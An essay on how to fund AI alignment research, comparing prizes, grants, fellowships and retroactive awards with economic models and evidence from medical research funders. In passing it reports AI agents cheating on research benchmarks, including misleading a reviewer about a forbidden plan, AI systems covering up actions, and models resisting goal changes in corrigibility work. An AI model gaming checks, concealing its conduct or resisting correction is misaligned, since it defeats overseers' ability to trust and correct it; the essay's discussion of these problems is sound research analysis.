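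*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests a similar approach to judging AI systems themselves. It defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training, and proposes testing systems on proxies not used in training as well as on new examples of the ones that were. Chen and colleagues did this with their secret benchmark, while the White-Box Estimation Challenge scored its final entries on new networks of the same kind. Adding a hidden task of a different kind would make a contest harder to game, but a program would still have to be able to score it, and it might miss the same danger as the other tasks.

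Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which contestants do too. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or described a forbidden plan misleadingly to get it past the reviewer. Only the lucky resubmissions got near the top of a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues warn that agents that push harder to raise the score could do much more damage.

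Their methods need a benchmark, so they can't be used on new or rare failures that nobody has built one for. They envision people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods, and people refining those methods. A prize could pay for the benchmark work, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did when it rewarded people for finding new weaknesses in large models. Its organisers needed reviewers to decide which weaknesses mattered, and AI agents that are good at raising scores do not make that decision any easier.

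## What grants, fellowships and hiring do differently

If AI agents can do most of the scored work, people will mostly be left with work that nobody can score. Someone may spend a year finding a better definition of a problem, or learning that an approach doesn't work. A prize is an awkward way to fund this work because most attempts produce nothing that a judge could reward.

### Who pays for failure

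Suppose a project takes six months, costs the researcher $40,000 in lost wages, and succeeds one time in ten. A $400,000 prize covers the researcher's cost on average, and the funder pays an average of $40,000 per attempt, the same as if it gave every researcher a $40,000 grant. But under the prize, nine out of ten researchers lose $40,000.

Economists often model dislike of risk by assuming that people value the logarithm of their wealth, so that losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it helps. A researcher with savings *W* who spends *C* on an attempt with a probability *p* of winning then needs a prize of at least

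(*W* − *C*) × [(*W*/(*W* − *C*))^(1/*p*) − 1]

The table sets *C* to $40,000.

| Chance of winning | Prize that covers the average cost | Prize needed with $60,000 in savings | Prize needed with $1 million in savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $80,000 | $160,000 | $82,000 |
| 1 in 4 | $160,000 | $1.6 million | $170,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $400,000 | $1.18 billion | $484,000 |

Nobody will offer a billion dollars for a six-month project, so no realistic prize would persuade someone with modest savings to give up paid work for a long shot. People who are rich, or whose employer pays them while they compete, need little more than the average cost. Prizes for risky work therefore tend to attract people whom someone else is already paying.

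A commenter on the last announcement of the AI Alignment Prize counted 16 awards and thought every winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to concentrate on it. The commenter, who was busy working on LessWrong and had not entered, suggested smaller prizes for good efforts that fell short.

Alexander Turner, who had won an award in the third round, replied that he had done the work in his spare time while researching the design of molecules and finishing his coursework. He also spent part of the school year as a teaching assistant because he had no research funding. When the commenter asked how long the work had taken, Turner estimated five to ten hours a week over a few months, plus a good deal of thinking on walks and in dull classes. Over twelve weeks, the weekly hours would total 60 to 120. He had the central idea within an hour of reading about the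 problem. For a second piece, he found the solution in about five hours, then spent three hours formalising it and five making it look nice.

Turner's reply disproves the commenter's generalisation but supports the reasoning behind it. He could compete because he had another income and an idea small enough to work on in the evenings. He could not have answered a question that needed a year of full-time thought that way.

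Contestants also have reasons to keep half-finished ideas to themselves, as the silence of many high scorers in ARC's contest suggests. The AI Alignment Prize required entrants to publish their work, but publishing early helped rivals. Salaried researchers lose less by sharing unfinished ideas. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team shares minor findings that it is unlikely to write a paper about, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Fellows in the company's fellowship programme wrote some of these posts. A contest organiser would have trouble judging the value of such findings.

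### Making early failure cheap

In 2011, the economist Gustavo Manso published a theory of how to pay people for trying new things. He concluded that the best scheme tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success.

Suppose a researcher works for two periods. The familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method is equally likely to be good, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time, or useless, in which case it never succeeds. The new method therefore has a 40% chance of success on the first try, which is worse than the familiar one. But if it succeeds, the researcher knows it is good and uses it again, and if it fails, the researcher goes back to the familiar method. The table shows the researcher's expected pay when each success that counts earns one unit.

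| What the funder rewards | Familiar method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both periods | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Success in both periods, but funding stops after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Success in the second period only | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The new method produces slightly more successes overall, but when every success earns the same, a little risk aversion would outweigh that advantage. If the funder dismisses people who fail early, the familiar method becomes the better choice. In this example, a consolation payment above 0.3 units to people whose funding stops makes the new method the better choice again. When only the second period counts, the new method pays 24% more.

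In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory on 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, the price, the colour, and how much sugar and lemon to use. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and admitted never having tried anywhere else. The most profitable strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade near the school. Anyone who moved the stand there without changing at least two other things would earn less than before.

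| How participants earned money | Found the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, but the experiment ended early if the first ten rounds went badly | 45% |
| The same, with compensation for an early end | 65% |

People who earned a share of all the profits mostly adjusted the previous manager's recipe. In the first ten rounds they chose a new location only half the time, compared with 80% for people paid only for the later rounds. People on a fixed wage explored a lot but less carefully. Only 55% of them kept full records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid only for the later rounds.

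Participants under the most successful contract earned nothing for the first ten rounds, although the result is often taken as support for secure funding. A prize with a distant deadline works the same way, because competitors aren't penalised for ideas that fail along the way. Unlike prize competitors, though, the participants got $10 for turning up and finished within about an hour, so they didn't have to worry about living expenses while they worked. The experiment therefore supports paying for later results, but it doesn't show how researchers should support themselves in the meantime, which is the problem that advance payment solves.

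It also gives some reason to doubt that a salary is enough without a later reward. That comparison is less certain, because with about 50 people in each group, the 20-point gap between the fixed wage and the best contract is only a little over two standard errors, while the gap between the best contract and ordinary profit sharing is more than four.

Researchers are repeating the experiment with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026.

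### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The best-known evidence from working scientists concerns two American funders of medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, describes its approach on its *Scientific Research* page as "people, not projects". It funds chosen scientists for seven years at a time and lets them change direction.

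According to a critique on the research blog Nintil, HHMI renews more than 80% of its investigators, who keep their support for a median of 16 years. Those it drops get two more years of funding while they look for something else. HHMI's first review is fairly lenient, and investigators think the reviewers care more about whether they have started uncertain new projects than about what they have achieved. The chance of renewing an R01, the NIH's standard grant, starts at about 30%.

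*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes, weighted to resemble the HHMI group. After appointment, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than any of their own earlier ones. Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks. However, if the investigators also published 39% more papers overall, the proportion of flops was about the same in both groups.

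The comparison depends on how well the weighting corrects for the fact that HHMI did not choose its investigators at random. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists had on average more than twice as many top-1% papers as the comparison group. Nintil points out that the statistical model of who gets appointed explains only 16% of the variation. The HHMI panel interviewed candidates and read their work, so it probably knew things that do not appear in publication records.

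Nintil compares choosing scientists by their track records to picking fund managers by their past returns, since a good record can reflect either skill or luck. If HHMI was better than the statistical model at telling the two apart, the comparison group would contain more scientists who had been lucky, and their results would then fall back towards the average. The comparison group's output of top papers did decline. A second method in the same study, which is less sensitive to differences in trend, gives a 43% increase in top papers instead of 96%.

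Prestige may explain part of that. Grant's *The HHMI Bump* describes a later study, also involving Azoulay, of more than 3,600 papers by 424 HHMI investigators. Papers published just before an investigator's appointment received 12% more citations than expected. HHMI's money could not have improved papers that already existed, so the extra citations must have come from status. If highly cited papers follow a typical power law, in which doubling the citation threshold leaves a quarter as many papers, 12% more citations would put about 25% more papers above any given high threshold. If the investigators' later papers got the same boost, it could account for more than half of the 43%.

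The NIH ran a similar scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gave scientists about $700,000 a year for five years. Its evaluators had a better comparison group, the finalists who had narrowly missed the award. They asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 papers. By Nintil's reading of the results, the 35 Pioneers did about as well as HHMI investigators and better than the finalists, who did better than ordinary grantees. But for the same money, ordinary R01 grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most simulated cases, more total citations.

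About 80% of the applicants whom the NIH turned down for the Pioneer Award did at least some of the research they had proposed anyway, and 24% did all of it, using other grants or no money. So some of the work credited to advance funding would have happened without it. Prizes have the same problem when they reward work that was already under way.

Grant terms may matter less for how scientists work than for which scientists apply. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a large sample of American professors an imaginary grant, varied its size and length at random, and asked how it would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Making a grant 15% to 30% larger or longer changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

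The professors also cared much more about a grant's size than its length. On average they would give up only about $50,000 to make a grant last another year. Myers and Tham estimate that researchers value a 1% increase in a grant's size nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in its length.

Professors may value a grant's length so little because most of them already have a salary. Advance payment probably matters more to people who would otherwise have to find a different job, as newcomers to alignment usually would. The tenure result also suggests this, since a long grant encouraged risk-taking only among people whose income did not depend on it.

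Funding interruptions matter to people on short contracts. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) examined R01 grants that the NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018 and found that in more than 20% of cases the new money arrived over 30 days late. As the title indicates, laboratories lose staff while they wait. Scientists normally receive a grant 8 to 20 months after applying. Michael Lauer, a former NIH deputy director, told Scientific American that small grants to individuals keep scientists perpetually raising money when they should be doing research. So researchers still have to compete for grants, but with proposals instead of results.

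The evidence for tolerating failure comes from a few researchers, and Manso is an author of the theory, the laboratory test and the HHMI comparison. The best-supported finding is that people take fewer risks when an early failure can end their funding. It is much less certain that long funding nearly doubles the number of outstanding papers.

### How alignment funders choose

Alignment has no programme as long as HHMI's. Alignment funders pay organisations, projects or people in training, and use different evidence to choose each.

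Coefficient Giving chose to fund Resolution as an organisation, largely because of its founders' record and plans. Resolution says it took six weeks to go from the first conversation to a confirmed $160 million grant, compared with the many months that scientists wait for an R01. It promises either to make progress towards alignment methods that deserve more confidence, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. A prize funder could hardly pay for the second outcome without defining beforehand what would count as good evidence of difficulty. Resolution can also choose researchers elsewhere to fund with some of the money.

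Resolution announced the grant in July 2026, so there are no results yet to judge the choice by. The extra $52 million doesn't depend on research results, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums once it has demonstrated success, so later funders will limit how much failure it can tolerate.

A grant competition is in effect a judged contest in which people submit plans. The first 60 grant holders in UK AISI's Alignment Project were about 7.5% of applicants, close to the 6% of entries that won main prizes in the AI Alignment Awards. Unsuccessful applicants waste the time they spent on a proposal, while people who enter a prize contest and lose waste the time they spent on the research. OpenAI has since given the project $7.5 million, explaining in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support independent research, including conceptual approaches, that people could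 pursue outside the leading AI companies.

MATS and the Anthropic Fellows programme select people. MATS places newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months, and the mentors help choose whom they supervise. Many of its former scholars now work in AI safety, but this is weak evidence of what the programme added, since mentors look for people who seem likely to stay in the field. Any selector's skill is also hard to measure, because the money and training help the people selected.

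Fellows at Anthropic work with the company's researchers, and some of their results are public. One fellow, Kola Ayonrinde, worked with Lindsey to improve a tool that Anthropic's researchers had built for reading which concepts a language model is using partway through its calculations (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). The original tool averaged many measurements of how the model's internal activity affects its output, giving each equal weight even though some were very noisy. The new version sorts the measurements into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It did better than the original in tests, and the code is public.

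That is a good result for a short project. It improves the mentors' own method, and a program could have scored it. One project can't show what fellows usually do, but a fellow who has a few months and needs a supervisor's good opinion has reasons to choose something like this over a new approach to alignment that might take years.

### Judging people before there are results

Paying in advance does not avoid the difficulty of recognising good work, because a grantmaker has to decide earlier than a prize judge and with less evidence. Yudkowsky objected to paying acknowledged geniuses because success in other subjects is a poor guide to success in alignment. That objection applies equally to choosing fellows or staff.

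A grantmaker can choose again later. Suppose 100 people apply to a funder that can pay for 40 quarters of a researcher's time. As in the earlier example of a judging panel, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Applications are a poor guide to quality, so judgments based on them have errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the funder gave the ten highest-rated applicants a year each, their expected quality would be about 0.77 standard deviations above the average.

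It could instead pay the best 16 for three months, then keep the better half for another nine, which also uses 40 quarters. If three months of working together halves the errors in judging quality, the eight who stay have an expected quality of about 1.14. The average over all 40 quarters, including those that went to people who left, is about 0.95. Choosing twice therefore raises the quality of the work by nearly 25% on the same budget, though it takes more of the supervisors' time.

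A supervisor should learn more from three months of someone's work than from a proposal. The supervisor can see how the person responds to objections, which ideas they drop and whether they notice their own mistakes. Wentworth lacked this kind of evidence when he had only a finished document to judge. Working with the person also helps when AI can produce a polished proposal or contest entry, because a conversation soon shows whether they understand it.

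The Rockefeller Foundation relied on this sort of knowledge when it was a leading funder of biology. Warren Weaver, who ran its natural sciences programme for more than 20 years, advised his officers to visit candidates in their laboratories and talk to them there. He had little faith in written references, since referees exaggerate because they assume everyone else will. He preferred to spend years getting to know hard-headed scientists and asking them about younger colleagues. He also told officers to fund only people they had no hesitation about.

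The 40-quarter example leaves out how the possibility of dismissal affects people's choice of project. Someone who knows that half the group will be dismissed in three months has a strong reason to choose a project that will look good by then. In the lemonade experiment, an early cut-off reduced the proportion of people who found the best location from 80% to 45%. A funder using short trials may end up ranking people accurately, but only on how well they do safe projects.

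Nintil discusses a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that the model assumes a fixed supply of projects, whereas researchers propose what they expect funders to support. If funders habitually end projects early, nobody will propose slow ones. HHMI reduces this problem by making the first review lenient and giving researchers who leave two years of funding. This costs more, and a funder can afford it only for people it is already fairly confident in.

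Supervisors' judgements can also share the same bias. If a mentor believes that a line of research is promising, a fellow who pursues it will seem talented, and one who argues against it may seem not to understand. Observing fellows for longer would not correct that. A fellowship programme could test whether close observation makes selection more reliable by asking mentors to predict, at the start and end of a fellowship, how people outside the mentor's circle would rate the fellow's work several years later. If the predictions made at the end were no more accurate, the mentors would have learned mainly how well the fellow fitted in.

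### People whom selectors miss

Weaver also gave his officers an example of someone they should not fund. The man was almost certainly the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees, but he did not wash and swore so violently that hardly anyone would work with him. He had no students and no job. Weaver used him to argue that personal qualities matter in a fellowship, which is probably right. But a prize for a discovery about oak trees could have gone to him, because the judges would not have had to work with him.

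Selectors can also overlook people because of nomination rules or a lack of past work. In the years that Azoulay and colleagues studied, scientists could not apply to HHMI. Their universities had to nominate them, and each university could nominate only a few. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* mentions that judging people by their past work has the advantage of letting scientists with unusual ideas get money to change fields. But this doesn't help people whose first good idea is the one they want to work on, and they make up much of the pool of potential researchers in a field as new as alignment.

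A contest is also a cheap way to assess many people. ARC spent $274,000 on ELK prizes and received 197 proposals. The same money would have paid for about three and a half of OpenAI's safety fellowships. ARC learned only a little about each entrant, but it did so from their attempts at a problem it cared about. Some entrants had been reading about alignment for only a few weeks.

People whom a contest discovered and selectors would otherwise have missed are harder to find. Turner is not an example, even though he was a student working on molecules when he wrote his winning entry, because he had first developed the idea for a successful internship application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

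Being overlooked by one funder is also less of a problem in fields with many. Most of the applicants who failed to win a Pioneer Award did at least part of the research they proposed, because American biologists have other places to apply. Alignment researchers have fewer places to apply. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far and also paid for much of the AI Alignment Awards, so a person it misjudges may have few alternatives. A prize with separate judges is most useful in that situation, because if the same people run the prize and the grants, their blind spots will affect both.

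Funders can also run a prize contest before offering grants or jobs. A contest for short pieces might take each entrant 10 or 20 hours, as Turner's second piece did, and it identifies people worth talking to. The funder can then pay them for several months, watch how they work and decide whether to continue. Entrants don't risk half a year's wages, and the funder doesn't have to choose from proposals alone. ARC used its ELK contest partly to look for people it might hire.

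### When a salaried team changes direction

Wentworth and others worry that scores and visible results draw researchers towards tractable questions. Paying researchers in advance ought to protect them, because they get the money whichever question they choose, but the recent history of interpretability suggests that the protection is limited.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking a network into parts that people could make sense of, then explaining how the parts combine to produce behaviour. The team had salaries, plenty of computing power and permission to fail. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team had moved to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

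Most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern urgency. Developers have mainly supervised models by reading what they write, including their written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is a poorer guide to its behaviour than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more important to inspect a model's internal activity directly. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not supposed to do. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was thinking, which is a natural question for people who study its internals.

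Another reason is that the original goal was hard to reach. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors built on tools for this translation, although the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made much the same change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and toward problems on which it had an advantage over others, with progress measured by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, described the new approach as working on proxy tasks that researchers can test on today's models. Neither team was competing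 for a prize, but both moved closer to the kind of work that a scored contest rewards.

The urgent reasons for this shift make it too simple to call it another search under the streetlight, as someone who agrees with Wentworth might. If a company is using models that can attack real systems, a team that could help catch them would need a strong argument for doing something else. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the measurable work has become more valuable, so even an employer who cared equally about both kinds of work would move people towards it. Wentworth's account would fit better if the teams had moved only because full understanding was hard, but Lindsey cites both difficulty and urgency, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

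The teams may also have left at a bad time. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that fully understanding neural networks is more achievable than most of the field came to believe. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They therefore trained second models to separate those concepts.

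Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence. In the last layer of the early image model that the field studied most, researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata reports that at least 99% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, two of the best-funded teams reduced their work on the question shortly before it became easier.

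A prize might not have kept people on the question longer. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a network's basic units, so a funder would have had to reward something like the quality of the second models, which Cammarata regards as a detour. Salaried teams could at least change course when they thought the evidence had changed, whereas ARC had to keep offering money in its matrix contest for a question it had come to think probably had no answer in the form it wanted.

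Work on the harder question continued because Goodfire made a different bet from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A single employer, however patient, can move its whole staff to something more pressing. A funder who wants work on an unfashionable question to continue would do better to pay several independent groups, or to write the question into the terms of a grant. Resolution's grant does something like this by paying for theory that an AI company might put off. But Resolution also chose theory partly because researchers can check it in more ways than they can check a rising score, so its staff too will work mostly on problems where they can tell whether they are right.

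## Awards that postpone the judgement

Paying several independent groups keeps more questions under study, but the funder still has to choose the groups in advance. With a retroactive award, the funder avoids this choice by waiting until the work exists and then paying for whatever has turned out well, without announcing a criterion beforehand. ARC made four retroactive awards when it announced the ELK contest. Schukraft (2023) announced a larger one, in which Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of a 2022 tournament on existential risk.

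The main argument for waiting is that quality is easier to judge later. If a few years' delay halved the judge's errors, the winner's expected quality in the earlier 40-entry model could rise from 0.97 to 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, without more judges.

Delaying an award improves the judgement only if new evidence appears in the meantime. Thornley's shutdown proposal is easier to assess now than it was in 2023, because people have since trained agents with it. A definition of agency that nobody uses or tests may be as hard to judge in 2036 as it is today.

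### The Corrigibility Research Fund

The most active experiment with retroactive awards in alignment is a small fund for research on corrigibility. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 during the year, about half in grants and half in prizes for work already done. Peter McCluskey, a long-time donor to alignment work, gave money to launch it. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, hosts the fund and must approve each payment. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chooses the recipients as an unpaid volunteer and may not give money to family or colleagues.

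Nobody has to apply for a prize. Harms looks through forums and preprints and asks people to email anything worth reading. The announcement gives no test of success, but it excludes research that notably speeds up AI in general. Theory is unlikely to win if Harms thinks it too esoteric to interest someone like Joe Carlsmith. This is an unusual way to state a standard, though researchers probably learn more from it than they would from the word "excellent".

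Harms gave $27,000 to six researchers in July and another $48,000 on 30 September (*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms 2026). The two rounds rewarded about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams, an average of a little over $3,000 per researcher. Open Philanthropy had given the same total, $75,000, to one organisation for one write-up.

Rubi Hudson received $14,000, nearly a fifth of the money, for the method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025). An AI system usually achieves its present goal better if nobody changes that goal, which gives it a reason to resist correction. Suppose a system expects 10 points if its goal stays the same and 4 if its developers change it. Blocking the change would lose it 1 point, leaving 9, so it does better by blocking. Hudson's method values each action by the reward the system predicts it would get if it could prevent the change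 without losing any points. Doing the task then scores 10, while blocking the change still loses a point and scores 9, so the system has no reason to resist.

Harms considered none of the past year's publications a huge leap, but called this one perhaps the clearest advance. Harms had missed it when it came out in October 2025, and admits in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* to being a bit embarrassed about that. An award without applications depends on what the judge happens to read. It also has no deadline, so Harms could correct the mistake a year later, when the paper was also a poster at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

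Harms cautions that the awards were more ad hoc than intended, that they reflect one person's perspective, and that the size of each one doesn't mean much. A single judge's blind spots directly affect the results, although Harms has paid people with opposing views. Harms is still arguing with Hudson about corrigibility on LessWrong, and set aside some of the prize money for a critic of the whole idea.

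Harms also deliberately passed over seven of the best-known contributors to the subject, including Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and Dai, in favour of people who had not yet "made it". This makes sense if the money is meant to keep lesser-known researchers working, but it is weaker as an incentive, since someone who did outstanding work for long enough would eventually stop winning.

### Why an unexpected award is a weak incentive

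Hudson finished the paper before the fund existed, so the $14,000 cannot have been a reason for writing it. The same is true of any award that nobody foresaw. Such an award can support the winner's next project and draw attention to good work, but it influences other researchers only if they expect similar awards.

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to spend a few weeks on a paper about corrigibility. The researcher thinks there is an even chance that the fund will still exist when the paper is ready, an even chance that the paper will fall within the next round's scope, and a one-in-five chance that Harms will then give it $14,000. The expected award is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $14,000, or $700. If the researcher were sure that the fund would survive and the paper would be in scope, the expected award would be $2,800, with the same prize and the same standards for winning it.

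Both doubts are reasonable. The announcement warns that the fund's long-term existence "is not guaranteed". It also said that prizes would go to research done in 2026, but the awards covered the past few years, so a 2025 paper could win. This helped Hudson, but people who had started work because of the announcement had to compete with research from earlier years.

Other parts of the scheme are already predictable. Harms promised $40,000 at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December. The September round came on time and paid $8,000 more than promised. The same work can win more than once, including in later years. Harms hopes such prizes will become "regular, predictable, and large", so that many researchers aim for them every year. That would require an endowment covering several years, a fixed scope, and enough past awards, with reasons given, for researchers to learn what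 Harms values.

A predictable award is also easier to game. Nobody can tailor a paper to an award that does not exist yet, but researchers who expect Harms to judge every December will study Harms's preferences. A funder could reduce this problem by fixing the money, dates and scope in advance but choosing the judges only when each round closes. Researchers would then have to write something that several plausible judges would respect.

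Even a predictable award arrives too late to cover a researcher's living costs during the work. An investor could solve this by paying the researcher now in return for a share of any later award, and Harms particularly wants to encourage these partnerships. They are modelled on impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a project. If an investor paid 20 researchers $1,000 each for the rights to any award and two of them later won $14,000 each, the investor would make $8,000, and the 18 who won nothing would keep their $1,000.

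Investors have to guess what Harms will like, which is much the same job as a grantmaker's, but they lose their own money if they guess badly. The arrangement also needs a bigger fund, because with about $100,000 a year in prizes, investors as a group cannot sensibly put more than that into corrigibility research annually.

A prediction market could also bring some of the reward forward. LessWrong holds an annual review in which members vote on posts from an earlier year. A comment under *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* suggests that accurate markets on the review's results could improve authors' incentives today. If the price was high, an author would know within days that traders expected the post to do well in the review. However, the traders would be forecasting the votes, so the market could be no better a guide to quality than the votes are.

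### A grand prize for solving alignment

A contributor to the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, suggested offering a very large prize to whoever solves the whole alignment problem. They thought such prizes had inspired many people in the past and brought publicity, and that the money could go to something else if nobody won. A commenter added that people aiming directly at the final goal might find shorter routes than those a funder would set out with smaller prizes.

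Other commenters objected that nobody has a test for whether alignment is solved. One of them could remember only prizes whose solutions were testable and fairly easy to specify. Others replied that the FTX Future Fund was already a willing funder, because it had put alignment prizes on its list of ideas. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt in November 2022. A prize that may take decades to win is worth little unless people believe the money will still be there, and Delaney advises setting prizes up through a reputable body with very little risk of bankruptcy.

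In Delaney's version, a vote by a diverse panel of AI safety researchers replaces the missing test, and the winner might receive billions of dollars. The number of panellists who must agree makes a large difference. The table is for a hypothetical panel of ten who decide independently, each with an 80% chance of accepting a solution that works and a 30% chance of accepting one with a hidden flaw.

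| Votes needed | Chance that a working solution wins | Chance that at least one of 100 flawed proposals wins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 97% | 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 68% | 15% |
| 10 of 10 | 11% | 0.06% |

With enough attempts, a simple majority would almost certainly award the prize to a failed proposal, and AI models make repeated attempts easy. Requiring unanimity prevents this but would probably deny the prize to someone who deserved it. It is also optimistic to assume that panellists judge independently. Panellists from one school would tend to make the same mistakes, while a diverse panel might include someone who thought the proposal addressed the wrong problem. That person would have less than an 80% chance of accepting it and, under a unanimity rule, could block the prize for good.

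Outsiders might also find the panel unconvincing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote a short study of a prize of up to $1 billion in autumn 2022. The study reports advice from Mark Xu of ARC that entrants need a clear idea of what a winning proposal requires, and that the approval of five alignment researchers would not provide one. It recommends choosing a question only if nearly all alignment researchers accept it, the intended entrants like it, and a sceptic has tried to find flaws in it.

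The study also estimates how much work a prize might attract. It starts from a guess that people have spent a million hours on P versus NP, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and multiplies by seven to cover the full set. An alignment prize that attracted a fortieth of that effort would draw 175,000 hours of work. A billion-dollar prize would then pay about $5,700 an hour, and a $100 million prize about $570 an hour, which is some eight times the earlier estimate for the ELK contest.

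These figures are very rough. The author spent about 16 hours on the study and later doubted the comparison, because the Millennium Problems have a prestige among mathematicians that an alignment prize would lack. The hourly cost applies only if somebody wins. If nobody does, the funder keeps the money and the entrants are not paid for their work, which the author thinks would damage the reputation of a field that is not yet well established.

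Delaney's own objection is that alignment will probably improve through many small steps, so a single prize at the end is not the best approach. If 50 groups each contribute something necessary, a prize for the group that completes the solution gives the others little reason to publish what they have. Delaney suggests intermediate prizes for partial results and promising failures, if the winners share their findings. An adviser quoted by Rethink Priorities preferred several $10 million contests to one of $100 million, because different contests would appeal to philosophers, mathematicians and experimenters. Someone would then have to judge partial progress, which a grand prize was meant to avoid.

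### Tournaments of builders, breakers and judges

A participant in the same EA Forum discussion proposed repeated tournaments based on ARC's game of builder and breaker. In each round, the organisers would match a builder and a breaker with a judge, who would moderate their debate. The participant preferred written debates because anonymity would help the judges stay impartial and make entering less intimidating. Each judge would see several debates, then rank the builders and the breakers separately. The best of each would go on to the next round and eventually win prizes.

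In the ELK contest, ARC had to come up with the objections itself. A tournament pays other people to do this, so the organisers don't need a list of objections before they start. The participant hoped that repeated play would produce a standard. For instance, if breakers kept raising the same problem, builders would learn that they needed to answer it.

A judge might find it hard to compare a builder who faced a strong breaker with one who faced a weak breaker. The participant proposed that the judge watch two builders each face the same two breakers, which takes four debates. If 32 builders and 32 breakers enter and half of each go through every round, the five rounds would need 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 debates, or 124 in all. If the judges choose the better builder 75% of the time, the best of the 32 has about a 24% chance of winning (0.75⁵), compared with 3% in a lottery.

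The larger difficulty is that a tournament always produces a winner, even if every proposal in it would fail. Breakers also win by persuading the judge that an idea is flawed, whether or not it is. The participant wanted leading alignment researchers to judge at least the later rounds, for legitimacy. The tournament therefore still relies on a few experts, although they hear the best case against each proposal before judging it.

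### The rolling hindsight prize

A comment under Delaney's post describes the most detailed scheme for postponing judgement. The scheme would reward whoever did most to make things go well in each of ten years, beginning in 2027. Ten juries would judge each year's work, one in each of the following ten years, and each jury would give $10 million to one winner or split it. The 100 awards would total $1 billion.

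Someone who did outstanding work in 2027 could win money from 2028 to 2037, up to a total of $100 million. Work done in 2036 would be eligible from 2037 to 2046. The fund would pay out $10 million in 2028, a peak of $100 million in 2037, and $10 million in 2046.

The design has advantages over a grand prize. Nobody has to decide that alignment is solved, partial progress earns money, and each jury can correct the one before. But it may give too much early money to work that impresses people immediately. The table shows what the awards for one year's work would be worth to a researcher when they did it, if they won the whole $10 million from each jury that recognised it.

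| Juries that recognise the work | Total received | Value if money a year later is worth 10% less* | Value at 30%* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | $100 million | $61 million | $31 million |
| Only the first five | $50 million | $38 million | $24 million |
| Only the last five | $50 million | $24 million | $7 million |

*Each year's delay divides the value by 1.1 or 1.3.

A fashionable idea that people abandon after five years would earn its author more than an idea that people took five years to appreciate. A funder who believes that hindsight improves judgement should therefore give later juries more money to award than earlier ones. Researchers would then have to wait longer to be paid, and many could not afford to.

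The funder benefits from the delay because it can invest the prize money. If its investments earned 10% a year, about $380 million set aside in 2026 would cover all $1 billion of awards. Delaney thinks such returns could more than double what a philanthropist can offer. Another commenter replied that the advantage disappears if the entrants have the same opportunities. If everyone can double their money in a year, a competitor values £1 million today as much as £2 million a year later.

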